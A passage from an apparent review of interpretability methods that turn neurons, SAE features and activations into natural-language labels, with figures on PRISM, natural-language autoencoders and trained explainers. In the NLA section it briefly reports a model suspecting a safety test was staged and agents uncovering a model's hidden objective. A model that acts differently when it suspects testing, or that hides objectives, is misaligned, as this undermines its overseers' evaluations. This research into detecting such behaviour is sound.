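In this case, labels that described the output did much worse on the input test and hardly better on the output test. The trade-off was more favourable for SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where labels based on promoted tokens passed the output test 56.5% of the time, against 49.2% for ordinary labels. Combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. Using both therefore seems better than replacing one with the other.

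Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared ordinary labels with promoted-token labels for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different but compatible aspects of the feature, and for another 23, the promoted-token label was a more general version of the ordinary one. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation. One feature's labels were "References to political events and milestones" and a description of days, weeks, weekends and months. Readers who saw different labels for this feature could disagree about it, even though both labels had passed.

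Output evidence can also help with features that have no label because no passage in the corpus activates them. The researchers activated 576 of 1,850 such features in Gemma. For 423 of these, the successful prompt was just the standard start-of-text marker and one token from the feature's list. Sentences written from a label worked for only 70. So the method is good at showing that a "dead" feature can activate, but activating it is weak evidence that its new label is right.

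Six graduate students in this study rated how faithfully labels for 100 Gemma features described what activates each feature and how it affects the model's output. The combined labels did best on both. Ordinary labels beat promoted-token labels on input, while promoted-token labels did better on output, though by less than the researchers expected. They note that people may find it hard to detect a feature's subtle effects across many texts. Like the crowd ratings of neuron descriptions, these ratings measure only a label's accuracy.

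### Several labels for one unit

Kopf and colleagues designed the PRISM method for polysemantic units. It collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activation range, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning, PRISM produced separate labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

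To score a label, the researchers generated text that fits it and calculated the chance that this text activates the unit more than a control passage does. A score of 0.5 is chance level. They reported the best score among a unit's five labels and the average of all five. GPT-4 wrote the comparison labels for GPT-2 XL for OpenAI, and the other comparison labels come from the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues that combines all three kinds of evidence.

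| Units | Best of five | Average of five | Comparison label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The main result, a rise from 0.64 to 0.85 on GPT-2 XL, compares the best of five PRISM labels with a single OpenAI label. As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five labels belonging to other neurons. The average label scored 0.52, and the best of the five scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's labels. PRISM's best labels scored much higher, so they do contain information about their neurons. But a reader sees all five labels without knowing which is best, and the average PRISM label was no better than OpenAI's single one.

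The main reason for having several labels is to cover more of what activates the unit, but neither score measures this coverage. A more suitable test would measure the share of activating text that at least one label covers, and penalize the method for wrong labels.

PRISM also produces five labels whether or not a unit has five meanings. For a feature that responds to units of time, nearly all five labels mentioned them, and most readers would recognise the repetition. Readers are more likely to miss it when the labels differ only in wording or context. In another control, the researchers formed the groups from random sentences, and the best of the resulting labels still scored 0.68 on average.

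In a small human check, one co-author labelled the groups for six units without seeing the machine's labels and rated how varied each unit's meanings were. Those ratings correlated highly with PRISM's measure of variety, but nobody tested whether five labels lead readers to better conclusions than one.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) translates activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to the original h. The researchers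 measure success as

share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. If the first average is 0.15 and the second is 0.5, the share is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of the text leading up to each activation. The summaries are short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the NLA keeps this style throughout its later training. The polished style of the NLA's text therefore comes from these summaries and isn't evidence that the text describes the activation accurately.

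The explanations do contain information about the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation, using "mouse" instead of "rabbit", and converted both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two activations changed the rhyme about half the time. In another case, explanations suggested that an early version of the model was fixated on the idea that an English-speaking user was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

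But the explanations also contain false claims about the text the model is reading, at a substantial rate that stays roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes are true more often than claims about specific details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims are similarly related to the context, which probably makes them harder to notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

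People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't directly check claims about what the model believes. In one safety test, the NLA's explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers showed that such signs of suspicion are more common when a test is less realistic, but they don't treat the rate as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, has a section headed "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say", which encourages readers to take the explanations more literally.

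Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested usefulness mainly with AI agents that had to discover a model's hidden objective. Agents with an NLA could find it without any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The explanations therefore contain useful leads, at least for a language model that can follow them up, but these tests didn't measure how often a person would believe a false explanation.

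### When every label scores near chance

An NLA describes one activation at one token, whereas a feature label has to cover every passage on which the feature activates. A 2026 forum post tried to write feature labels by combining several NLA descriptions. The experiment used 40 features from a 262,000-feature SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For each feature, an NLA described the peak activation in each of the five most strongly activating passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a label from the five descriptions. The experiment compared these labels with those from a variant of the method and with ordinary labels based on the five passages themselves.

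The test used passages ranked sixth to fifteenth by activation, mixed with passages that activate other features. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance for all three methods. A third test converted labels and passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured whether each label was closer to the activating passages than to the others. About 40% of each method's labels were closer to the others.

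That figure is less alarming than it seems because labels unrelated to their features would also fail about 50% of the time, and 16 failures among 40 features are not clearly different from the 20 expected by chance. The third test is also unsuitable for some labels. "Opening delimiters" could be an accurate label for a feature that activates on opening brackets, but the phrase is not close in meaning to the passages that contain them. Labels written from NLA descriptions often named this kind of structure.

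The detection result is harder to dismiss. With 20 passages for each of 40 features, a guessing scorer's average would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so labels that were even moderately informative about these passages should have raised the average detectably above chance.

Some evidence suggests that the labels failed. One feature's three strongest passages were about selling goods on the website Redbubble, and its ordinary label focused on that. The fourth passage was about a shop selling honey, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. No label based on the first five passages could have predicted the seventh and eighth. The author concluded that splitting the passages by rank was a mistake. In such a large SAE, many features activate rarely, so even a feature's sixth-strongest passage may be weak.

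The test itself may also be faulty, because ordinary labels have scored well above chance in other studies, such as the one by Korznikov and colleagues. When the standard method fails along with the new one, the experiment can't show which is better, and a fault shared by all three conditions becomes more likely. Some simple controls would help locate it. The author could score the labels on the five passages the explainer used to write them. If the labels fail even there, the fault is probably in the explainer, the scorer or the way the code prepares the passages. If they succeed there but fail on the next ten, they are too narrow. Scoring a few features with obvious meanings, such as one that activates on a single word, would show whether the scorer can recognise a good label.

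Until someone runs these controls, the result is weak evidence against NLA labels in particular. It gives more reason to distrust labels based on five top passages, whichever method produced them.

### Longer and more fluent labels

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to avoid labels that sound reasonable but have nothing to do with their features. The model proposes several labels for a feature, and another model writes text to fit each one. The method selects the label whose text activates the feature most and rejects the others, including some that sound plausible. For one Gemma feature, text written from the Neuronpedia label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions" did not activate the feature at all. The new label named the programming language Dart and several of its components, and text written from it activated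 the feature strongly.

On their measure of how well labels guide a model to write text that activates a feature, the new method scored 46% in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Neuronpedia scored 40%, so a simpler method closed most of the gap.

The new label for the Dart feature has about 30 words, and the old one has 11. Some of the advantage of long labels may come from how labels are scored. Suppose a label lists five topics, only one of which activates the feature, and a model writes one sentence about each, giving activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The score that He and colleagues use in training takes the highest activation, 10, so this label does as well as one that names only the right topic. The label also passes the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues if the five neutral sentences have zero activation,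 because its average activation of 2 is higher than theirs. But its precision is 0.2, and a reader would be wrong about four of the five topics. Taking the best of PRISM's five labels has the same weakness.

Length alone is probably a poor guide to a label's accuracy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer labels may do better on their input test and concise ones on their output test. That explanation fits their results poorly, because joining three labels, which presumably gave the longest text, did well on the output test and badly on the input test.

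A label's fluency is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write labels directly from a feature's direction, using existing Neuronpedia labels as examples. On one set of new features, the labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% of the time in the best case and 4% in the worst. The models write a label in both cases, and its wording may not show which case applies. Meng and colleagues point out that even agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct, since Neuronpedia's labels are themselves guesses from activating passages.

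The NLA study has the clearest evidence that explanations can be more informative even when they are less well written. As training continued, the explanations became more informative while the quality of the writing declined. Rewriting the finished explanations to remove contradictions, or condensing them to two or three sentences, made the reconstructed activations substantially worse. This is not surprising, since both kinds of editing removed information, but it means that tidying these explanations for human readers would make them less complete.

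Nobody seems to have tested whether longer or more fluent feature labels persuade people more. They plausibly do, because a specific detail looks like the result of careful observation. Specific details are also what NLAs most often get wrong. Written explanations from ChatGPT did not improve people's judgments in the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, but that study didn't vary the explanations' length or fluency. A randomised experiment could test the effect by giving some participants a short false label and others a longer, better-written version of the same error.
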